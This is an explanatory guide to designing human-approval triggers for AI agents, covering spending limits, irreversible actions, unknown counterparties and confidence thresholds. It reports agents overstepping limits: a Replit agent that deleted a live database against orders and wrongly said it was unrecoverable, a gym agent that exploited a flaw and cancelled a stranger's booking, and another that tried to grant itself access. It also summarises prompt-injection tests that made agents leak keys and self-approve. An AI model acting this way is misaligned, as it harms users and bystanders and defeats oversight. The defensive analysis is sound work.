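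A company can also ask its bank to limit instant transfers in euros. Banks must let customers set a maximum per day or per transaction, according to Elvinger Hoss' *New Regulation on Instant Credit Transfers*, a law firm's summary. Magnetiq Bank's *Changes in SEPA payments new limits for instant payments* announces both options to its customers. A bank is likely to reject a payment over the limit without asking the company's approver, so it makes sense to set this limit higher than the amount that triggers the company's own approval.

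Customers can change that maximum at any time before they place an order, so an agent with full access to the company's online banking might raise the limit and then make the payment. Under the text from the Council of the EU, raising a spending limit online would require strong customer authentication. A company can adopt the same rule today by requiring a person to approve any change to a limit, whatever the amount.

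The new regulation would require banks to suspend payments that they have objective reasons to suspect, but it specifies that a payment is not suspicious just because it is unusual. A company that wants every unusually large payment reviewed therefore can't rely on its bank's fraud checks and has to arrange the review itself.

### What limits miss

The €4,800 invoice is within every limit in this section. It is the only payment to that account today, and the agent is working at its normal pace. However, the limits do not cover who owns the account.

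Limits also miss destructive actions that cost little. A command that deletes the company's only backup may cost nothing to run, affect one file and stay inside the agent's assigned folder. It counts as one action, the same as deleting a temporary file.

Other harms can't be measured by amount or number. An agent that emails a confidential bid to a competitor has sent only one message to one recipient. The gym agent made only one cancellation, which cost nothing. Limiting its scope to the user's own bookings would have stopped it, but only if someone had thought to set that limit. Requiring approval for every cancellation would also have worked, but the agent would have paused even when the user wanted to cancel one of his own classes.

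## Actions that cannot be undone

A trigger for irreversible actions fires when nobody could restore the earlier state afterwards, or when restoring it would cost more or take longer than the company can accept. Irreversibility comes in degrees, so a company can judge an action by asking who could restore the earlier state, at what cost, how quickly, and what would stay changed for other people even then.

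| Action | Who can restore the earlier state | Cost and time | What stays changed for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Anyone with access to the file's history | Seconds, for as long as the history exists | Usually nothing |
| Deleting a database that has a tested backup | A technician | Minutes to hours, without the data entered since the last backup | Users lose the service for a while, and perhaps their latest entries |
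| Deleting a database that has no backup | Perhaps a recovery specialist, perhaps nobody | Days or weeks of rebuilding from other records, if any exist | Customers may lose their records for good |
| Sending an email | Nobody, once the recipient has read it | A correction takes a minute | The recipient knows what it said and may have acted on it |
| Making an instant bank transfer | In practice the recipient, by sending the money back | Little if the recipient is honest, the whole amount if not | Someone else has the money |
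| Publishing private data | Nobody | Taking the page down is quick but leaves every copy in place | The people concerned remain exposed |

Whether a command can be undone depends on what has been saved when it runs. Version control software keeps only the versions of a file that someone has saved to its history, so if an agent overwrites an afternoon of work that isn't in that history, the work is lost. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m., a deletion at 5 p.m. loses 15 hours of data. A backup counts as tested only after someone has restored data from it. Until then, it may turn out to be empty or damaged. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could delete both it and the database with the same password.

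### Why waiting can be worth money

Economists worked out the case for delaying irreversible decisions by studying land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), considered choices such as whether to develop a wild valley. An owner who waits can still build later, but development cannot be undone. Building now therefore gives up the chance to act on any better information about the valley's value that may arrive, and the owner should count that loss as part of the cost of building. This holds even for an owner who cares only about average results. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, and Henry called its influence on the decision the irreversibility effect.

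The €4,800 invoice can serve as a two-period example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new account belongs to a thief, in which case the company owes nothing and any payment is lost. If the invoice is genuine, the supplier gives the company a €96 credit on its next order for payment today, or €72 for payment tomorrow. Someone can ring the supplier on a number already on file, which costs €2 of working time. The answer comes tomorrow and is always correct. The average result of each choice is:

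- Pay today: 0.99 × €96 − 0.01 × €4,800 = €47.04
- Pay tomorrow without ringing: 0.99 × €72 − 0.01 × €4,800 = €23.28
- Ring, and pay tomorrow only if the account is genuine: 0.99 × €72 − €2 = €69.28

A company that ignored the chance to learn more would compare only the first two results and pay today. The phone call makes waiting the better choice. The call prevents an average loss of €48 and costs €2, so it is worth €46 to a company that has not yet paid, but nothing to one that has.

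If the bank could reverse the transfer tomorrow without loss, the company would do best to pay today and ring as well, for an average result of €93.04. Waiting is worthwhile here because the transfer is irreversible. If the chance of theft is below about 0.54%, or 1 in 185, the larger credit outweighs the risk and the company should pay at once. The chance is probably well below that for an account the company has used for three years.

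The argument depends on someone learning something during the pause. An approver who reads the same invoice as the agent and clicks "approve" takes up time and may add no information. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, as when seats sell out, a filing deadline passes, or a hacked server keeps leaking data while the agent waits for permission to shut it down. In such cases the company has to compare what it would lose by acting with what it would lose by waiting, and letting the agent act may be the better choice.

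### How software recognises these actions

The simplest way to decide which actions need approval is a fixed list. A developer decides in advance that the tools for paying, sending, publishing and deleting need approval, and the software checks each call against the list. Such a list is easy to read and test. It works badly for general-purpose tools because it identifies them only by name, and a tool that runs any command can either display the contents of a folder or erase them.

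Tools can also carry labels that describe their effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, defines four. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. According to a post from the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), software should assume the worst on all four when a tool has no labels. However, many tools lack labels, and not every program applies these cautious defaults.

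MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive", so "destructive" does not mean the same as "irreversible". Moving a file to the bin is destructive, but anyone can restore it. A payment adds an entry to the bank's records, so a developer could honestly label a payment tool as non-destructive. Software that paused only for destructive tools would then send the €4,800 without approval. A company would do better to apply its triggers to every tool that lacks the read-only label.

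The labels come from whoever supplies the tool, and that supplier may be careless or dishonest. The protocol's maintainers warn that a server can claim a tool is read-only "and delete your files anyway". The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires programs to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

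While the group was designing the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a program could do with information it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that programs should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The group compromised by calling the labels hints and letting each program decide how much weight to give them. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is closer to Hosmer's view and advises against basing any decision about using a tool on an untrusted server's labels.

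That advice seems slightly too strict for deciding when an agent should stop for approval, because a false "destructive" label only causes an unnecessary pause, while a false "read-only" label can lead to the company losing its data. A company could therefore accept any label that adds a pause, but accept a label that removes one only if it trusts the source.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

A language model can also judge each action as it comes up. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines such a model with a fixed list. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files, and an "action guard" checks every action first.

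The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file counts as always irreversible, so it requires the user's approval, while scrolling down a page is never irreversible and goes ahead without it. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible because it might open a menu or place an order. For these uncertain actions, a language model checks the proposed action and the task history to determine whether a person must approve it. Its instructions are to look for effects such as changes that are hard to undo and consequences for other people, and to require approval when unsure.

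The researchers tested the prototype with 24 attacks. Some were direct requests to read private files, and others used fake software updates or web pages with hidden instructions. None of the attacks worked against the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private keys that give access to other computers, and to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. This is a good reason to keep the approval page where the agent cannot reach it.

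These results don't show how much the action guard contributed, because by default the agent also worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without the user's files or passwords. In three scenarios, the agent asked permission to read a private file but failed even with approval, because the file was not in the sandbox. In another, it printed system settings that could have included secret keys, but the sandbox had kept the keys out. To measure the guard alone, the researchers would have had to run the same attacks with the guard on and the sandbox off.

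Twelve people also tried the prototype on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it should not ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo, while two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Participants wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions. The sample is too small to show much, but the objections fit the idea that people mind approval requests less when the action is hard to reverse.

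### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live production database, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore it, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

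A trigger on every command that can delete or overwrite live data would have stopped the agent before the deletion. Lemkin had given the right order, but only as text to the model, and the software did not enforce it.

The data was recovered, so the agent was wrong to claim that the deletion could not be undone. That mistake did little more than alarm Lemkin, but an agent could just as easily report a working backup that does not exist. The software should therefore get information about backups from the backup system rather than from the agent, and a person should test the backups.

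### A cancelled place on a waiting list

The Australian gym case from the previous section harmed someone who had nothing to do with the agent. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on Anthropic's Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, its user only asked whether he could move up the waiting list, but the agent removed another member. When he told it to reverse the cancellation, it replied that the member would have to rejoin at the back. It also admitted that it should have tested the step before carrying it out.

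The day after ABC News broke the story, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security and intelligence agency, published a notice saying that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal (ASD, 2026). The agency relied on the ABC report, so its notice is not independent confirmation.

A trigger for irreversible actions would have stopped this cancellation if it covered lasting effects on other people. The stranger had not chosen to give up the place, as someone cancelling his own would have, and neither the user nor the agent could give it back. A suitable rule would pause any action that takes something from a third party that the user cannot return. ASD similarly recommends human review and approval, particularly where an agent's actions may involve other users or outside services.

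The wording of the approval request would also have mattered. The user would probably have said yes to "Move up the waiting list?", while "Cancel another member's reservation?" describes the same action and would have given him a reason to refuse.

The same trigger would have missed what the agent did earlier. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent had used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. These bookings broke the gym's rules, but they were reversible because the user could cancel them at any time. Preventing them would have required a scope limit, such as a ban on booking beyond the dates shown to members.

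### A thousand irreversible payments

Every payment the invoice agent makes is an instant, irreversible transfer. If the software paused every irreversible action, it would hold all 1,000 payments a month, and nearly all of these would be false holds.

The company therefore has to consider the size of the loss too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they would do if wrong. For payments, a company can combine the two in one figure:

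unrecoverable loss = amount × share that the company could not get back

If an agent sends €4,800 to a thief by instant transfer, the unrecoverable loss is €4,800. If the company could pay by card instead, and expected to get 90% back by disputing the charge, the unrecoverable loss would be €480. With a threshold of €2,500, the agent would wait for approval before making the transfer but not before making the card payment.

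In the invented distribution of payments from the previous section, 120 a month exceed €2,500. The existing €5,000 limit already holds 50 of them, so the new trigger adds 70 reviews a month, which take three and a half hours. It catches the €4,800 invoice, along with many presumably honest ones. If an agent makes only instant transfers, the trigger has the same effect as lowering the limit to €2,500. It is more useful when the agent can choose between payment methods, or when one rule has to cover payments, emails and deletions.

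Emails and deletions have no price, so the company needs rougher measures of loss, such as how many people an action affects and whether it exposes private data. According to the same framework, having too few categories will cause harmless actions to be held for approval, and having too many makes them hard to maintain. The company still needs limits on totals, since small losses can add up.

### Making actions reversible

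A company can also redesign actions so that people can correct mistakes, and fewer actions then need approval. For the invoice agent, the simplest change is to delay payment. Suppose the invoice arrives at 10 a.m. and the software sends all payments at 5 p.m. Until then, the money is still in the company's account and anyone in finance can cancel the transfer. The supplier has seven hours to answer the phone, though it waits a few hours longer for its money.

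Delaying a payment prevents theft only if someone uses the time to check it, for example by ringing the supplier. Otherwise the thief still gets the money, only later. Delays work better for mistakes that people notice by themselves, such as an email to the wrong address that the sender spots ten seconds later.

With soft deletion, the software hides a record and removes it permanently only after a set period, perhaps 30 days. Most accidental deletions would then do little harm. However, the company pays for the extra storage and may have to erase some personal data sooner if the person has a legal right to that. An agent told to free disk space might also remove the hidden records early, so permanent removal needs a separate rule that either requires human approval or forbids it.

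Agents can also work on a copy. After Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases. An agent can then make mistakes in the development copy without affecting the live one, and the software has to check only the step that changes the live version. That step still needs careful review, because a harmful change can look fine on test data.

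Staged release limits how many people a mistake reaches. A shop with 200,000 customers might show a new price to 1% of them first, so that an error affects 2,000 people before someone withdraws it. This suits prices because the shop can refund the difference, but not private data, which a single reader can copy.

A refund is a compensating action, a second step that offsets the first. The same framework recommends plans in which every step has a compensating action. But compensation often restores less than it appears to. For example, the gym member could rejoin the waiting list only at the back.

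All of these methods work only if the company controls what it wants to restore. It can cancel a payment that is waiting to go out at 5 p.m. and recover a record from its own bin. Once money reaches someone else's account, the company depends on that person to return it. An honest supplier who received €4,800 by mistake probably would, but a thief would not.

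## Dealings with unknown people, companies and agents

Unlike limits and the trigger for irreversible actions, which depend on the action itself, the trigger for unknown counterparties depends on who the agent is dealing with. The company can compare a regular supplier's request with that supplier's usual prices, amounts and bank account, but it has no such record for a stranger, who may also be trying to deceive the agent.

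A thief can keep an invoice below the limit and copy a supplier's name, logo and writing style, but cannot create three years of invoices that the company has already paid. The thief also has to change the account number to receive the money, so the software should check that number as well as the name.

### Identity, history and authority

Before an agent deals with someone, the company needs answers to three questions:

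- **Identity:** Is this who it claims to be?
- **History:** Has the company dealt with it before?
- **Authority:** May the agent deal with it on this matter?

A new supplier can prove its identity and still have no history with the company. An email in the name of a long-standing supplier may come from someone else. Permission to pay a supplier's invoices does not give an agent authority to send that supplier the customer list.

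The history question is the easiest to build a trigger on because software can answer it from the company's records. Establishing identity usually requires outside evidence, and establishing authority requires a rule that someone in the company has written.

Proof of identity does not settle authority, though people often treat it as if it did. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an agent that could file requests for access to company software. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. A better identity check would not have helped, because nobody was impersonating anyone. Vuppala proposes giving the agent a connection that can only look up access rights,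 and having a separate service change them once an approver has agreed.

### Five kinds of unknown counterparty

| What is new | What could go wrong | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A payee the company has never paid | The supplier may not exist, or the company may owe it nothing | A contract or purchase order from the company's own files |
| A known supplier's bank account | A thief may be using the supplier's name | A call to a contact already on file |
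| An outside email address | Private information may reach the wrong person | A colleague who knows the recipient, or an address in a signed contract |
| A website or software package | The page may contain instructions aimed at the agent, or the package may run harmful code | A technician's review, or a list of approved sources |
| Another company's agent | It may have no permission to agree to what it offers | Confirmation from that company of what its agent may do |

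For email, the software has to check the full address, because senders can choose any display name and a false address may differ from the real one by a single letter. A familiar domain isn't always enough, because millions of strangers share the domains of the large free email services.

An agent can usually read an unfamiliar web page without approval, provided that it asks before it logs in, uploads a file or pays. If it had to ask before opening every new website, it would be of little use for research. Software packages need a stricter rule because installing one can immediately run its code with the agent's permissions. Language models also sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can publish harmful code under one of those names for an agent to install.

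### When a known supplier changes its bank details

The €4,800 invoice names a known supplier but lists an unknown bank account. Criminals make a lot of money from this combination through what the FBI calls business email compromise. They break into or imitate an email account that the victim trusts, often to redirect a payment.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about this type of fraud, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Complaints rose by 16% from 2024 and losses by 10%. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The category includes more than fraud involving changed bank details, and the data exclude an unknown number of victims who never report to the FBI (CyberScoop, 2026).

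Victims sometimes get their money back. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team pursued 3,900 cases of fraudulent transfers, including other types of fraud, and got banks to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. In one case, a city government office in Oregon had wired more than $6 million to the account of another fraud victim, whom scammers had told to send money on to Hong Kong. The city didn't know the account, but the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze it a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri complained. The receiving bank queried the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

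When a company pays by instant transfer, EU law requires the recipient's bank to make the money available within 10 seconds, so the company needs to check the account before it pays.

For the €4,800 invoice, someone should ring the supplier on a number the company held before the invoice arrived. A number printed on the invoice could lead to the thief. So could a reply to the email, even if the address is correct, because the thief may control the supplier's mailbox. The caller should ask the supplier to read out its account number. If the caller instead reads out the account number on the invoice and asks the supplier to confirm it, a busy clerk may just say yes.

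A thief might send the company a new phone number first and a new account number a few weeks later. Contact details therefore need the same protection as account numbers. The agent should not be able to change them, and a phone number that changed recently should not count as a contact on file until someone has confirmed it by calling the old one.

### Trusted payees and payee verification

European payment law already treats adding a payee as riskier than paying one again. Under Article 13 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank must apply strong customer authentication when a customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees. It may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on the list, but can still require it for any payment. The European Commission reasoned that repeat payments to confirmed payees carry little risk. Britain has the same rule, in the FCA's *Article 13 Trusted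 beneficiaries*.

The invoice company can copy this arrangement by letting the agent pay listed accounts but allowing only a person to add or change them. It still needs its limits on amount, because Article 13 sets no maximum. It also needs a single list. If each agent could build its own, the company would trust any payee that its least careful agent had added. The European Banking Authority has been asked whose list applies in a similar case, where several people can pay from one bank account and each has a personal list of trusted payees.

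A newer rule helps confirm who is being paid. Since 9 October 2025, the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to check the payee before a customer authorises a transfer. The customer's bank sends the name and account number the customer entered to the payee's bank, which compares them with its records. The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026) lists four possible results. The last column of this table suggests how the invoice company could use them.

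| Result | What the bank tells the payer | What the agent's software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name and account belong together | Continue, unless another trigger fires |
| Close match | The name of the actual account holder | Pause, unless a person has already accepted that difference, such as a missing "Ltd" |
| No match | The money may go to an account that the named payee does not hold | Pause |
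| Verification not possible | The bank could not complete the check | Pause if the account is new |

None of these results blocks the payment, and the regulation requires banks to ensure that the check does not prevent the payer from authorising it. The payer has to decide whether to go ahead, and may have no right to a refund after ignoring a warning. When an agent enters the payment, the warning goes to the software, which may do no more than log it unless the company has programmed a pause.

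Companies can also switch the check off when they submit payments in bulk. A company that sends its payments in a daily batch to leave time for cancelling mistakes should keep the check on, because switching it off removes the warning for every payment in the file.

A match shows only that the account holder has the name that was submitted. A false invoice might ask for payment to "our new collection partner" and give the account number of a firm the thief owns, in which case the name and account would match. The software should therefore submit the supplier's name from the company's own records, not the name on the invoice. Even then, another business may have the same or a very similar name, so the phone call is still worth making for €4,800.

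### How agents identify themselves

Similarly, online shops need to tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. Two protocols from late 2025 address this with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with partners including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 records a user's instructions in signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate describes what the user wants to buy and on what conditions, a cart mandate covers a specific purchase, and a payment mandate connects that purchase to the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October 2025. An agent using it signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to see whether the request comes from an agent Visa has approved.

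Vuppala describes two older standards that can serve a similar purpose within a company's own systems. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user while the system records both identities. Rich Authorization Requests can restrict a permission to one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. He adds that neither standard defines what the user may delegate.

A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text. The holder may be dishonest or may have stolen the key, and the goods may not exist. An agent misled by a web page can also send a correctly signed request for the wrong thing.

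Suppose the supplier's own agent sends the invoice agent a signed message with the new account number. The signature is good evidence of identity, and the company has three years of history with the supplier. The invoice agent should still pause, because the supplier may never have authorised its agent to change bank details, or that agent may be passing on a thief's email that it took for genuine.

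### Agents and manipulative sellers

A seller can also identify itself truthfully and then lie about what it sells. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents cope with such sellers in a market simulated at Microsoft. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything the customer wanted, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The businesses were invented restaurants and contractors, and their agents exchanged messages, offers and payments with the customers' agents. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

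One test of manipulation compared an honest business description with five dishonest ones. Three used fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. The other two contained text disguised as system instructions (prompt injection). The stronger of these looked like an emergency alert and claimed that rival restaurants were under FBI investigation.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually sent the manipulative business an average of fewer than one of three possible payments, although Gemini's average rose to 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business. The small models were also particularly susceptible to fake awards and reviews.

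All the models accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, a weakness that a seller can exploit without lying. In one of the least lopsided results, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't know whether they are, so a dishonest seller may only have to answer first.

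The total benefit to customers fell when agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning).

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The simulated market also kept no memory of past dealings. The researchers did not test an approval step, so the results show the risk but not how much a pause would reduce it. They do suggest that the pause should be triggered by records rather than by the model's impression of a seller. Sales text cannot change the list of accounts the company has already paid, so software that checks this list would stop the first payment to a new account even if the model were completely convinced. The approver could fall for the same fake awards, so the approval request should separate the seller's claims from facts that someone has checked.

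### When an unknown party becomes known

An agent should treat a counterparty as known once a person has checked it through a channel that the counterparty did not supply. A completed payment is not enough, because a transfer to a thief also goes through. If one payment made an account trusted, a thief could send an invoice for €40 and then one for €4,800 a week later. The supplier's confirmation that the money arrived is much better evidence, as long as it comes from the contact on file.

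Approving one payment to a new account should not automatically make the account trusted, because the approval covers only the payee and amount in the request. The approver can decide separately whether to trust the account. The company can also apply a lower cumulative limit to the account for the first few months.

The company's record should state who checked the counterparty, when, how and for what purpose. A supplier might then count as known for invoices but not for receiving staff files.

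That status should lapse when any detail the check relied on changes. For a supplier, this includes its account number, contact details, legal name or owner, but not its logo. A website needs a new check if its domain changes hands, and a software package needs one with each new version, because the earlier review covered only the old code. A new signing key or wider permissions should also trigger a new check of another company's agent. Years without contact are also a good reason to check again.

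Only the affected part of a counterparty's known status needs to lapse. The supplier in the example can remain known for orders and for invoices payable to its old account while the new account is unconfirmed.

### The cost to honest newcomers

Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 monthly payments go to new accounts, and the company receives one false invoice a year that names a new account. Fraud then affects one in 12,000 payments overall, but one in 240 payments to new accounts. Checking all 240 by phone at €2 per call costs €480 a year, a tenth of the €4,800 that a thief could take. But the recipients of the 239 genuine payments wait longer for their money.

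Those recipients are mostly new businesses and suppliers that have changed banks. Some will wait more often than others for reasons they can't control. According to The Paypers, 1,095 of Germany's 1,105 listed payment providers answered payee verification checks in October 2026, compared with 11 of 21 in Bulgaria. Bulgaria joined the euro area that January and has until 2027 to comply. A check on an honest supplier is therefore more likely to return "verification not possible" if the supplier's bank is Bulgarian than if it is German.

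If the agent also chooses suppliers, new sellers may never get to send an invoice. An agent that has to pause for every new seller can finish sooner by using a previous one, even if the new seller is cheaper.

The company can avoid much of the delay by checking a supplier's account when it signs the contract, weeks before the first invoice is due. It could also let the agent place small first orders without approval, for instance up to €100 each and €500 a month across all new sellers. Fraud by those sellers could then cost the company at most €500 a month, and honest sellers could start building a history.

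## Low confidence and missing information

An invoice can be within the limits, come from a regular supplier and name the usual bank account, and still leave the agent unsure what to do. Suppose a €900 bill for printer paper looks almost the same as one the agent paid last week but has a different invoice number. The agent can't find a delivery record, so it can't tell whether the bill is for a second delivery or the supplier has billed the first one twice.

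An agent can be set to stop for approval when information is missing or its confidence is low. Missing information is often easy to program for, because software can detect an empty field. Low confidence is harder, because someone has to choose a threshold and find a confidence estimate reliable enough to compare with it.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the agent's probability of being right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the company loses (1 − p) × L on average. If it asks, and the reviewer catches every error, the company pays *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

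(1 − p) × L > c

A limit on amount rests on a similar comparison, but uses an average error rate for many payments, whereas *p* here describes one action.

Suppose it costs €6 for someone to spend nine minutes checking a doubtful payment. If a mistake would lose €4,800, the agent needs to be more than 99.875% sure before it acts alone, which means fewer than one error in 800 payments. Paying an honest supplier twice might cost only €40, for the hour it takes to get the money back, so 85% confidence is enough to risk that error.

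Reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch only 60% of errors, a review prevents an average loss of 0.6 × (1 − p) × L. This makes asking less useful, so the confidence the agent needs to make the €4,800 payment without approval falls to about 99.79%, even though the payment is no safer.

| Loss if the agent is wrong | Confidence needed if the reviewer catches every error | Confidence needed if the reviewer catches 60% |
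|---|---|---|
| €40 | 85% | 75% |
| €480 | 98.75% | 97.92% |
| €4,800 | 99.875% | 99.79% |
| €50,000 | 99.988% | 99.98% |

No single threshold fits all of these. With a threshold of 85%, the agent could risk an average loss of €720 on a €4,800 payment to save a €6 review. With a threshold of 99.875%, it would ask for review even when it was 99% sure and a mistake would lose only €40, so the company would spend €6 to prevent an average loss of 40 cents. The ε in A2H's confidence trigger should therefore vary by action. The software can calculate it as 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss if the action is wrong.

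By this rule, the agent that reports 95% confidence in the €4,800 payment should ask, even if that figure is accurate, because acting alone would cost €240 on average. At 95% confidence, it should ask about any payment where a mistake could lose more than €120.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, derived this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. The machine could decline to classify an unclear character, which researchers now call the reject option. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the costs. If a correct answer costs nothing, that threshold is c/L, the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error. At a threshold of 1 in 800, people check 800 borderline cases on average to prevent one error. At €6 each, those checks cost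 €4,800, the same as the loss they prevent.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to interruptions in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His LookOut program read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It did nothing if the chance was low, prepared the appointment if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between. Horvitz also wanted software to consider what the user was busy with, since a question is more disruptive at a bad moment. If the end of the month raised the cost of a review to €30, the confidence needed to make the €4,800 payment without review would drop to 99.375%. But the money at risk would be the same, so it might be better to hold the payment until the approver had time.

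### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

Chow's and Horvitz's systems asked because their designers had programmed them to. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, examines whether an agent that pursues people's interests would choose to defer by itself. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot doesn't know the action's value to the person, *U*, which may be negative. The person does know, and allows the action only if *U* is positive. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative:

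average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

In the earlier example, the €4,800 invoice earns a €96 credit if it is genuine and has a 1% chance of being false. Paying at once is worth €47.04 on average, and not paying is worth nothing. If a person who can always tell whether the invoice is genuine decides immediately, the average is 0.99 × €96 = €95.04. The €48 gain is the (1 − p) × L from the asking rule, assuming the review is free.

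The result fails in several situations. An agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, so it will act alone if asking has any drawback. Acting may also be better if the person makes mistakes. In this example, waiting is worse than paying if the approver judges genuine and false invoices correctly less than about 66% of the time. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the incentive to wait can also disappear when programmers have given the agent a faulty model of what people might want. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's incentives to make it pause. The payment software can enforce the pause regardless of what the agent has calculated.

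### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest confidence estimate is a number that the software prompts the model to give for how sure it is. This works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the number comes from the same model that made the decision and is based on the same documents.

Software can instead run the decision several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine runs out of ten recommend paying, it records 90% confidence. This takes ten times as much computation as a single run and reveals cases where the model's answers vary. It misses errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by a false invoice that all ten read.

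A third source is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. Tokens are words or parts of words and numbers. A low probability on one digit of an amount may point to a smudged scan. High probabilities on every digit of an account number suggest that the agent copied the number correctly, but the account could still belong to a thief.

Evidence can also come from outside the model, such as a failed payee check, an invoice that doesn't match the order, or two records with different account numbers. A company can use past cases to estimate probabilities from these signs. If 30 of 200 mismatched invoices were wrong, the next mismatched invoice has roughly an 85% chance of being right.

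*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes combining signals from the agent's whole run, including how widely the model's probabilities were spread in the early steps and how its confidence changed from step to step.

Someone has to compare an agent's confidence figures, whatever their source, with what actually happened. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of decisions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, an agent might state 99% confidence for 600 payments and get 98% of them right, and state 90% for another 400 and get 80% right. The gaps are 1 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 4.6 percentage points, or 0.046.

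A trigger also needs confidence to be higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that states 95% confidence for every payment and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify which payments to hold.

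High confidence thresholds are hard to verify. The company would need about 2,400 payments in a row without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is wrong less than once in 800 payments when it claims that level of certainty. At 1,000 payments a month, this would take more than two months even if the agent claimed that certainty for every payment, and some errors are discovered much later.

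### Confidence over many steps

A payment depends on several steps, and an agent's confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the payment will be right. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time at each of five steps, from reading the invoice to entering the account number. If the errors are independent and every step must succeed, it gets about 95% of payments right. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the rates for each step don't combine this simply, because an agent that retries a failed step may still succeed. Errors can also be linked: if the agent mistakes one supplier for another at the start, it may then compare the invoice with the wrong order and the wrong account, with high confidence at each step.

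The same paper therefore defines calibration for whole runs separately. Of the runs that reach a given checkpoint with an estimated 95% chance of success, 95% should succeed. For an escalation trigger, the commit point is the checkpoint that matters.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at each step the probability that the whole task would succeed. The tasks were text-based simulations of household tasks, games and online shopping. Training scored these estimates against the actual outcomes, using a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An estimate of 95% therefore gets a penalty of 0.0025 if the task succeeds and 0.9025 if it fails.

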